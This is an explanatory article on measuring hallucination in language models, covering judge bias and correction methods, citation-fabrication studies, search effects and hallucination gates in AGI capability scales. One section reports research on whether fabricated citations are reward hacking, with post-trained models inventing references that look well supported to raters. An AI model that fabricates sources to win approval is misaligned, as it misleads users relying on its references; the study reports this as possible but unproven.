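If the other 970 verdicts are right, the true rate is between 4.0% and 7.0%, so this evidence can't show whether the model passes a 5% gate. The middle figure is almost the same as the lower bound, so it isn't a compromise between the two bounds. Investigating some of the unresolved items gives a better estimate. If 6 of 10 randomly chosen unresolved references turn out to be invented, the estimate for all 30 is 18, and the estimated rate is 58/1,000, or 5.8%.

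The bounds can be very far apart. In Zhao and colleagues' baseline test, they are 16% and 62% for Claude Sonnet's references. Leaving out the unresolved references gives 29%.

Unresolved items can also be mostly genuine. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, confirmed 40 citations through other sources, and left 33 unresolved. Counting those 33 as hallucinated would double GPT-5's false alarms on this group, from 33 to 66. The group contained only genuine citations by design, so it can't show what share of unresolved citations is usually genuine.

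### Judges with the same blind spots

If a judge learned the same misconception as the model it tests, it will accept the error. Its sensitivity is then lower for that model than for others, and a correction based on a different model's answers will be wrong. In the first example, correcting an observed rate of 8% with a sensitivity of 0.85 gave 4.9%. If the judge detected only 55% of this model's confabulations, the true rate would be 0.04/0.51, or 7.8%, and the system should have failed.

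*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can depend strongly on the model it grades. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. Fiedler measured each judge's accuracy with Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, the Gemma 4 judge had a J of 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.53 when grading Qwen.

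This gap is not evidence that the judge is lenient towards its own family, because the Mistral judge had a similar gap, at 0.09 and 0.38. Something about Gemma 3's biology answers made them hard for both judges to grade.

Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but it scored 11.5 to 12.7 points lower in the raw grades. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened this false gap to 21.8 and 33.0 points, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. The correction divides any mismatch between the models by J, so a weak judge magnifies it. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting both error rates and J, with confidence intervals, separately for each tested model.

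Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent checkers, each with a sensitivity of 0.85, would catch about 94% of hallucinations, but three checkers with identical blind spots would still catch 85%. Ren and colleagues tried majority votes of three and five models on AuthenHallu and got F1 scores of 58.9% to 62.7%, below the 63.9% of the best single model. They attribute this to correlated errors.

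### What a hand-checked sample can repair

The most direct remedy for a judge with blind spots is to check some of the tested model's own items by hand. An evaluator can use these labels to estimate the judge's error rates for that model, or ignore the judge and count the hallucinations in the hand-checked items.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which adding a judge to a fixed number of hand labels reduces the variance of the estimate. By their formula, if the true hallucination rate is 5% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 96%. The checker in the first example does not meet this condition, and correcting its output would give an estimate with about 40% more variance than the hand count alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition,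 although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

Fiedler's preferred method, PPI++, combines both sources. It starts with the hand-counted rate and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the hand-checked sample. Suppose people find 5% of a sample hallucinated, while the judge flags 9% of the sample and 8% of the full test, so the sample was apparently a little worse than average. With a fraction of 0.5, the estimate becomes 5% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 4.5%. The fraction shrinks towards zero for a poor judge, so the estimate approaches the hand-counted rate. On the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

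Evaluators can also hand-check the flagged and cleared references separately. In the first example, reviewing all 80 flags would show that 38 are false alarms and 42 are inventions, so the rate of invented references is at least 4.2%. The seven missed inventions are harder to find because a small random sample of the 920 cleared references would probably contain none of them.

Hand labels are uncertain where people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Three trained annotators independently labelled half of the AuthenHallu conversations. Their agreement on whether a response was hallucinated was 0.59 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 74%. Part of the gap between a detector's F1 of 64% and a perfect score may reflect unclear cases, which more labels from a single annotator would not settle.

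## How often do current models confabulate?

Hallucination rates published in 2025 and 2026 range from below 1% to 98%, and a single model can get 13% on one test and 87% on another. Much of this spread comes from what the evaluators asked for, whether the model could search, and what they counted as a failure.

None of the studies described here reports VRP@k or Hall@k by name. Studies of references come closest, because their evaluators look up every reference and report what share are real and what share are invented.

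### One missing reference

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 passages from published biomedical papers, each with one reference removed. The models had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal and year, plus a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, had no web search. Each response contains at most one reference, so the results correspond to VRP@1 and Hall@1.

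Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for each title, reviewed the possible matches by hand, and sorted 24,518 responses into four groups:

- *verifiable* (30.9%): the paper is real, and at least one identifier leads to it
- *partial match* (12.0%): the paper is real, but no identifier leads to it
- *fabricated* (55.4%): no index lists a paper with that title
- *declined* (1.7%): the model refused to supply a reference

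The fabricated share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that produced no verifiable references. For the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Opus 4.8's figure is low partly because the model declined 52.1% of the time; 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time and fabricated 13.0%, so its rate is higher than Opus 4.8's only if refusals are included in the denominator.

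A verifiable reference can still be wrong in its details. Topaz and colleagues also checked the journal, year and authors, with these results for three of the strongest models:

| Model | Verifiable | Authors correct, among verifiable references | Every field correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

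No model did better than Opus 4.6 on the last measure. The five 2026 models averaged 31.8%, and the full set of 26 averaged 14.9%.

Across all models, 97.1% of verifiable references had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the coauthors. This may be because other texts often shorten a reference to "Smith et al.", which omits the coauthors, but the study doesn't test this explanation. Its scoring accepted lists that ended in "et al.", so a model could have avoided the error by writing "et al." instead of inventing names.

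In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that had already appeared in print. Topaz and colleagues wanted to know whether the same text would lead models to fabricate that reference again. It seldom did, and the models mostly invented different papers. These passages may be harder than ordinary ones, because a claim that once cited an invented paper may have no real paper to support it. The published sensitivity analysis keeps the same mix of passages, so it can't show whether they are harder.

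The study also doesn't check whether a real paper supports the passage. If an item has to be relevant to pass, the share of verifiable items is an upper bound on VRP@1.

Among models from the same developer, larger ones gave verifiable references more often. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave one in 2.2% of responses, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%. Newer models also tended to do better, which may be partly because their training data extends to a later date.

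### Garbled references and invented ones

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked all 69,557 they returned. As in Zhao and colleagues' study, a program compared each reference with records in publication databases and scored the match, here from 0 to 100. Naser counts the 40,529 references that scored at least 80 as real and the other 41.7% as hallucinated. The hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

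Those rates are probably much too high. Of the references in the hallucinated group, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of these near matches and judged 71 to be real. It also judged 8 of 75 lower-scoring references to be real. If the same proportions hold across the hallucinated group, about 17% of all references were not real.

Lowering the threshold to 65 gives a range of 9.3% to 23.8%. It also drops Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last and GPT-5-nano from second to fifth. Naser concludes that the models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones, because only 6% of the references that failed the stricter threshold did not detectably resemble an indexed publication. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found that more than half of all responses named a title that no index contained.

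The hallucination rate varied widely by subject. At the stricter threshold, it was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that training data contains more of the AI literature, much of which is free online, than of paywalled engineering papers.

The hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent and influential" references and 55.0% for requests for "seminal and foundational" ones. It was higher for recent references in every model, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding for recent date ranges. Both rates exceed the overall 41.7%, so they must cover only part of the data, and the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

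Newer models didn't always have lower rates. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Under the looser threshold, Anthropic's rate still rose, but by less.

As a control, Naser put the same topical questions to the models without asking for references. The program found no references in any of the 3,030 responses. A response without references can't contain an invented one, so the control doesn't show how the models behave when someone asks for references. Naser's conclusion that fabrication is caused by the prompt, and is not an intrinsic tendency of the models, goes further than this evidence supports.

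Agreement between models was a useful filter. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model produced matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those from three or more. Repeating a request to the same model worked similarly, with a match rate of 28.6% for references that appeared once in three attempts and 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. Many of the invented references are therefore confabulations in the narrow sense described in the first section, answers that change from one run to the next. However, filtering by agreement between models also discards real papers that only one model produces.

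### Does a longer list contain more inventions?

In Naser's data, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the two lowest hallucination rates at the stricter threshold, but they also returned the fewest references, 3,555 and 3,293. The other eight models each returned between 6,802 and 8,952 for the same prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5-mini (28.9% against 11.4%) but returned almost twice as many confirmed papers (6,023 against 3,149). Someone compiling a long bibliography might prefer DeepSeek-V3.1 and accept the extra checking.

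These are differences between models, so they can't show whether asking one model for fewer references would lower its rate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to testing this by varying the instructions given to the same model. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The study concerns post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Naboulsi suspected that post-training encourages reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An answer with references looks well supported to a rater who doesn't check them, so training on such ratings could reward fabrication.

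Twelve versions of open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The versions came from three model families, each at four stages from the base model, before chat training, to the final release. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

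| Instructions | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the question | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Give at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

The base models rarely cited anything, and one gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so their low figures don't show that they cite accurately. When the prompt asked the post-trained models for a longer answer but didn't mention citations, the rate was about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the rise to 73.7%.

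Part of the rise occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fabrication. Naboulsi checked this by adding the number of citations to the statistical model. In a later analysis of fifteen language models, this lowered the odds ratio comparing the request's effect on post-trained and base models from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The extra citations account for a good part of the request's effect, but the request also seems to increase fabrication in other ways.

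The evidence for reward hacking is mixed. For obscure works, the share of answers containing a fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. Most of the rise came with the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, but it did not. A separate preference model, given only surface features and not whether the citations existed, favoured the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

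Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model that simply follows instructions would also produce two citations when told to, and telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The study's headline citation counts come from a first check against databases, which labelled 21.7% of the 40,840 citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. These labels agreed with a human's on only 46% of a sample, so the counts should be treated with caution. A language model with web search then re-examined the citations that the databases had not confirmed, and a further correction covered some that they had confirmed. In the corrected data, 33.6% of all answers, including those without citations, contained a fabrication. The 42.9% is a share of citations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

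None of these studies tested the effect of list length directly by requesting five, ten and twenty references on the same topic from the same model. Zhao and colleagues compared lists of five and eight, but the longer lists came with a different writing task.

### What search fixes

Topaz and colleagues, Naser and Naboulsi all tested models without search, but many people now use chatbots with search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) switched search on and gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers. The models had to return a BibTeX entry, a structured record that typesetting software turns into a reference. This is easier than the student's request because the model doesn't have to choose the paper.

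The models got 83.6% of the fields right, left out 10.1% and fabricated 1.8%. The rest were partial matches or details from other papers. But only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every applicable field. That figure would be about 23% if errors in different fields were independent, so errors tend to occur in the same entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the author, title and venue are often wrong together when a model retrieves the wrong record, while other entries have a single mistake.

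The author check was also lenient, because it compared only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match lowered accuracy on that field from 90.7% to 79.6%.

Field accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was:

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
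| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the decline as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. Their data also suggest another cause. Among recent papers on AI, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Both years fall after the October 2024 knowledge cutoff its developer gives, so memory can hardly explain that drop. Search engines may not have indexed the newest papers yet, which would make a hallucination test's results depend on the week someone runs it.

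Copying records from a database helped, as in Szeider's study. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models write an entry and then revise it against an authoritative record, which raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

#### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models cite real sources and represent them accurately. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The instructions require citations for factual claims.

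For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge splits the answers into claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. The rate is the share of checked claims that fail, with at most five claims sampled from each answer. For programming, the rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, function or argument. The average in the last row therefore mixes per-claim and per-answer rates.

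| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in programming.

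Search reduced faulty references proportionally more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that their source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. Checking only whether references exist would therefore give GPT-5.2-thinking with search a failure rate of about 6%, even though the sources didn't support about half of its claims. Fan and colleagues think one cause of the unsupported claims is that the models often can't open the PDFs they find.

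The rates are high partly by design, since many of the questions concern niche material and a true claim still fails if the cited source doesn't contain it. The judge is fairly reliable, though the evidence is limited to claims from ten answers. In 87.9% of cases, it agreed with human annotators about whether a claim was supported, while two humans agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases.

When the models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose in later answers in a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again. This is another reason to doubt that errors in a list are independent. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

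In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure artworks and papers and about fictitious ones. The models abstained more often on the fictitious items and hallucinated more about the obscure ones. They may have learned just enough about an obscure paper to guess instead of abstaining. An evaluation that uses only fictitious items could therefore underestimate how often a model invents details about real ones.

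#### Search on easier questions

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests and safety measures, contains an earlier comparison of tool access. The results for gpt-5-thinking are below. LongFact tests long answers about concepts or specific objects, and Min and colleagues' FActScore tests biographies.

| Test | OpenAI, browsing off | OpenAI, browsing on |
|---|---|---|
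| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped most with the biographies, but every rate was already low. According to Fan and colleagues, tests like LongFact tend to cover subjects that are well documented on the web. Other models had more room for improvement. Without browsing, the highest FActScore rate among the seven models in OpenAI's chart was 37.7%, while the highest among the five models in the browsing chart was 5.7%.

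SimpleQA is also too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, and about 3% of the answer key is wrong, so there is little room left to distinguish better models. The benchmark is still useful as a closed-book test. Haas and colleagues used the corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got an F-score of 55.6%.

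### Leaderboards and system cards

AA-Omniscience is harder. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. When it launched in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

In later results from Artificial Analysis, which include GPT-5.5 but predate GPT-6 Astra, different models again led on accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57% at its highest reasoning setting. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%, counting only the best version of each model. Under the benchmark's definition, 17% means that Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer to about one in six of the questions it didn't get right, so its share of wrong answers among all questions must be lower. Artificial Analysis has since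 moved to version 1.1, whose main result is a "Net Score", so older Omniscience Index values may not be comparable with newer scores.

Developers' own figures are often harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported on September 4 that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra had fallen to 4.2%, from 12.2%. The 4.2% could describe claims or whole answers, on easy or hard questions, with search on or off. So although it is higher than any of the rates for gpt-5-thinking in the table above, it doesn't show that Astra hallucinates more than the previous year's model.

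OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the error rates on some of its safety tests don't represent ordinary use, because OpenAI builds those tests from cases that earlier models handled badly. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards, because the datasets and graders change.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%. If it answered the remaining 32.7% correctly, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted and 18% of those it didn't answer correctly. Only the 18% is the same kind of rate as the 17% for Grok 4.20, and the questions were different.

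The same card includes a false-premise test, in which the user's question assumes something untrue. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accepting a user's false premise is a different weakness from inventing a reference unprompted, though both can be called hallucination.

### Why the figures don't fit in one ranking

The clearest evidence comes from models that appear in more than one study. All the results below are without search.

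| Model | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% of references hallucinated (Naser) | 92.6% of claims on research questions hallucinated (Fan and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% of responses fabricated (Topaz and colleagues) | 87.3% of claims on research questions hallucinated (Fan and colleagues) |
| GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% on FActScore (OpenAI) | 87.3% of claims on research questions hallucinated (Fan and colleagues) |
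| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6% of references confirmed as real (Naser) | 2.2% of responses verifiable (Topaz and colleagues) |

In the first two rows, the lower rate measures only whether a paper exists, while Fan and colleagues also require it to support the claim. In the third row, the subjects also differ, and writing a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page is much easier than answering a detailed question about a research paper.

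The gap for Llama 4 Scout has two likely causes. Naser let the models cite any papers on a topic, and they tended to cite famous ones. The confirmed papers had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, whereas a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Topaz and colleagues wanted a reference for one particular passage, so the model couldn't just cite a well-known paper on the topic. They also required a working identifier, which Naser did not.

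Models sometimes rank in the same order on different tests even when their rates differ. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout come in that order both in Naser's confirmed references and in Topaz and colleagues' verifiable ones. But the order doesn't always hold so clearly. Naser found rates of 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while on Fan and colleagues' research questions the two are almost equal, at 92.6% and 92.9%. GPT-5-mini is apparently much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 at naming real papers but no better at describing what they contain.

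## How do these scores decide a capability level?

On Chojecki's scale, a system that invents more than 5% of what it retrieves can't reach the middle levels, however well it plans or uses tools. The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) he draws on also sets the limit at 5%, but it applies that limit to a different test, and a system that exceeds it loses only 4 points out of 100.

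### The Autonomous AI scale

The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale is modeled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they can extract. AAI-0 is a scripted program that repeats fixed steps, AAI-1 is a language model that uses tools, and AAI-2 is a system that improves itself. The next levels are AAI-3 ("Baby AGI") and AAI-4 ("Full AGI"). A further set of conditions defines AAI-5 (superintelligence).

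An evaluator scores the system on ten axes. For each axis the evaluator chooses two anchors, L for a strong baseline system and U for a target such as a team of experts, and converts the raw result r to

(r − L) / (U − L),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. These are Chojecki's default minimum scores for the upper levels, with the two confabulation gates added at the bottom:

| Requirement | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
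|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (uninterrupted actions) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality (share of task families handled) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Planning (depth of completed plans) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Memory and persistence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy (success with tools as interfaces change) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision (gains from the system's own changes) | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
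| Sociality (gains from several agents cooperating) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment (robots) | optional | optional | optional |
| World-model fidelity (accuracy of stated probabilities) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput (good-quality tasks per dollar) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| VRP@k | 0.85 | 0.85 | none printed |
| Hall@k | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | none printed |

The levels also have conditions on change over time. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep improving for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must also keep 80% of its overall score for seven days while interfaces and software libraries change and no one makes repairs. To reach AAI-3, it must find and integrate a new family of tools, and the resulting improvement must disappear when the evaluator removes them.

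The overall score is the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean. The evaluator raises each axis score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and takes the nth root, where n is the sum of the weights. A zero on any axis makes the index zero. To assign a level, the evaluator starts at AAI-4, works downwards, and stops at the first level whose conditions all hold. The basic level definitions set no pass mark for the index, which only has to improve or hold steady, so the level depends mostly on the minimum scores.

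The confabulation gates fit awkwardly into this procedure. Chojecki introduces them later in the preprint, as requirements for promotion "to AAI-2/3", and does not add them to his main table. Every other compulsory minimum rises from AAI-2 to AAI-3, but these two stay the same, so they can't help distinguish the two levels. He gives no values for these gates at AAI-4, so his rules, taken literally, would give that level to a system that met the AAI-4 conditions even if it had failed the confabulation gates for AAI-3.

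A system that meets every other condition for AAI-3 but has a Hall@k of 0.06 presumably falls to AAI-1. However, the definition of AAI-1 includes a self-revision score of 0, and this system has a score of at least 0.4, so it would have no level under a literal reading. Chojecki surely doesn't intend either result, but anyone who applies the scale will have to write the missing rules.

The preprint reports only synthetic results, so it can't show how the gates work in practice. Chojecki made up four archetypes, gave them scores from 100 simulated runs, and makes no claims about actual systems. The "Self-Improving" archetype reaches AAI-2 by narrow margins, such as a memory score of 0.51 where the minimum is 0.5. The preprint reports no VRP@k or Hall@k for this archetype, so the example doesn't apply the confabulation gates.

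The invented index values don't match the printed formula. The archetype "Agentic LLM" has a self-revision score of 0.00, so its index should be 0, or at most about 0.2 if the 0.00 is rounded. The table lists 0.40, the ordinary average of its nine scores.

### Recall on the memory axis

The memory axis already includes a retrieval score, so a separate gate might seem redundant. Before rescaling, the axis score is the average of two numbers:

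- *retention*, which falls as the system forgets faster. It is 0.37 if the system loses half of what it knew within the shortest acceptable half-life, and 0.61 if that takes twice as long.
- *recall at K*, the share of the relevant logged facts that appear among the first K results.

Recall at K does not count invented items. Suppose someone asks an agent which suppliers it contacted last week. Its log lists four, and the agent names all four plus six companies it never contacted. Its recall at 10 is 4/4, or 1.0, while its Hall@10 is 0.6. If its retention is 0.61, its raw memory score is 0.80, well above the minimum for AAI-3 if the anchors leave it unchanged.

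World-model fidelity comes closer to measuring confabulation. The agent states a probability for a claim, and the evaluator squares the difference between that probability and the truth (1 or 0). The penalty for a false claim is 0.81 if the agent gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.25 if the agent gave it 0.5. The axis compares the agent's average penalty with that of a simple reference predictor. It penalizes confident errors, but only about claims for which the evaluator asks for a probability, and a list of suppliers normally doesn't include probabilities.

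The gates therefore meet a need, and Chojecki models their tests on human memory research. Alongside VRP@k and Hall@k, he requires a working-memory span and a delayed recall score at least equal to the human median. He gives no human comparison for the 0.85 and 0.05 thresholds.

### Four points out of a hundred

The human comparison comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests.

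The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that gets all 100 points is an AGI. Three domains cover memory (working memory, storing long-term memories, and retrieving them), and two cover sight and hearing. The other five are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and speed. GPT-4 got 27 points and GPT-5 got 57.

A system can earn 6 retrieval points for fluency, tested by tasks such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, and 4 for avoiding hallucinations. To earn the 4 points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, with search and other tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 4 points for fluency and 0 for avoiding hallucinations.

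Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify the denominator for this test's error rate, although that choice can decide whether a model passes a 5% limit. A model that refuses every question could receive the full 4 points. An evaluator could withhold the points from such a model, since they treat datasets as usually necessary but not sufficient, but the definition has no minimum answer rate to support that decision.

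Their example questions also test whether a model rejects a false premise, which SimpleQA doesn't test. One asks what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, though he never fought there, and another asks for the context of a famous line that it wrongly attributes to Winston Churchill. SimpleQA's questions are meant to have an answer, so a model could do well on them and still invent details of Napoleon's campaign.

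The 5% test is a gate only for the title of AGI, which requires all 100 points. For any lower score, it is one item worth 4 points, so a system that passed everything else but invented half its answers would score 96.

This scoring adds the points together, so strengths can make up for a severe weakness, even though Chojecki calls it "non-compensatory in spirit". Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They describe a system with 90 points but none for memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the sum.

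### One weak score under different rules

Would a stricter kind of average solve this? Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares several by treating them as one family. With n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how much a strong score can offset a weak one. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

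In a hypothetical example, a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and lower in the tenth, and a gate requires at least 50 in every domain.

| Tenth score | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Gate at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87 | 86 | 86 | pass |
| 40 | 85 | 83 | 80 | fail |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | fail |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 | fail |
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | fail |

The average hardly changes as the tenth ability's score falls to zero. The geometric mean is more sensitive, but mostly when that score is near zero, where measurements are least trustworthy. A drop from 60 to 40 lowers it by 3 points, while a drop from 1 to 0 lowers it by 57. Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, even though its memory storage score is 0, because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10.

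Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By his calculation, GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure and 58 on an ordinary average, while GPT-4 scores 7 and 27. He argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. This is weak support, since two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing.

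He also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and its other scores stayed the same. His formula would give a geometric mean of about 54, while the ordinary average would rise by 3 points. A developer who wanted a better geometric mean would work on the worst domain first, which is the incentive Fourati and Chojecki both want.

Even the strict averages lower the score very little for confabulation, partly because hallucination is scored within a larger domain, retrieval. A system that scores 0 on hallucinations and full marks on everything else still gets 60 out of 100 in retrieval for its fluency. Its overall arithmetic mean is 96, its geometric mean 95 and its harmonic mean 94. If hallucination were a separate domain, the geometric and harmonic means would both be 0, so the result depends on how the evaluator divides the domains.

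The other reason is that an intolerable hallucination rate can convert to a high score. Suppose an evaluator does give confabulation its own axis and enters it as 1 − Hall@k, with the other nine axes at 0.9. A system that invents one item in 20 has a geometric mean of 0.905, and one that invents one in five has 0.889. That difference is too small to decide between the two systems, but someone who relies on their references would find the second far worse.

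Chojecki's anchors could fix this. If L is 0.80 and U is 0.95, the system that invents one in five gets 0 on the axis and an index of 0. But setting L at 0.80 amounts to a gate at 20%, and the evaluator still has to justify that threshold.

He also offers a penalty for uneven profiles, which multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. For the system with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, this lowers the index from 0.72 to 0.24. If the lowest score is instead a 1 − Hall@k of 0.80, the penalty lowers the index by only another 6%.

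### Percentiles and graded evidence

A level can also depend on what share of people the system outperforms. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework cited by both Chojecki and Hendrycks and colleagues, defines levels by performance percentiles and treats breadth of ability separately from depth. Hendrycks and colleagues use percentiles to score one of their tests, the visual puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices. A system below the 50th percentile of people earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1, and one at the 90th or above earns 2. One set of puzzles is given in words and another in pictures.

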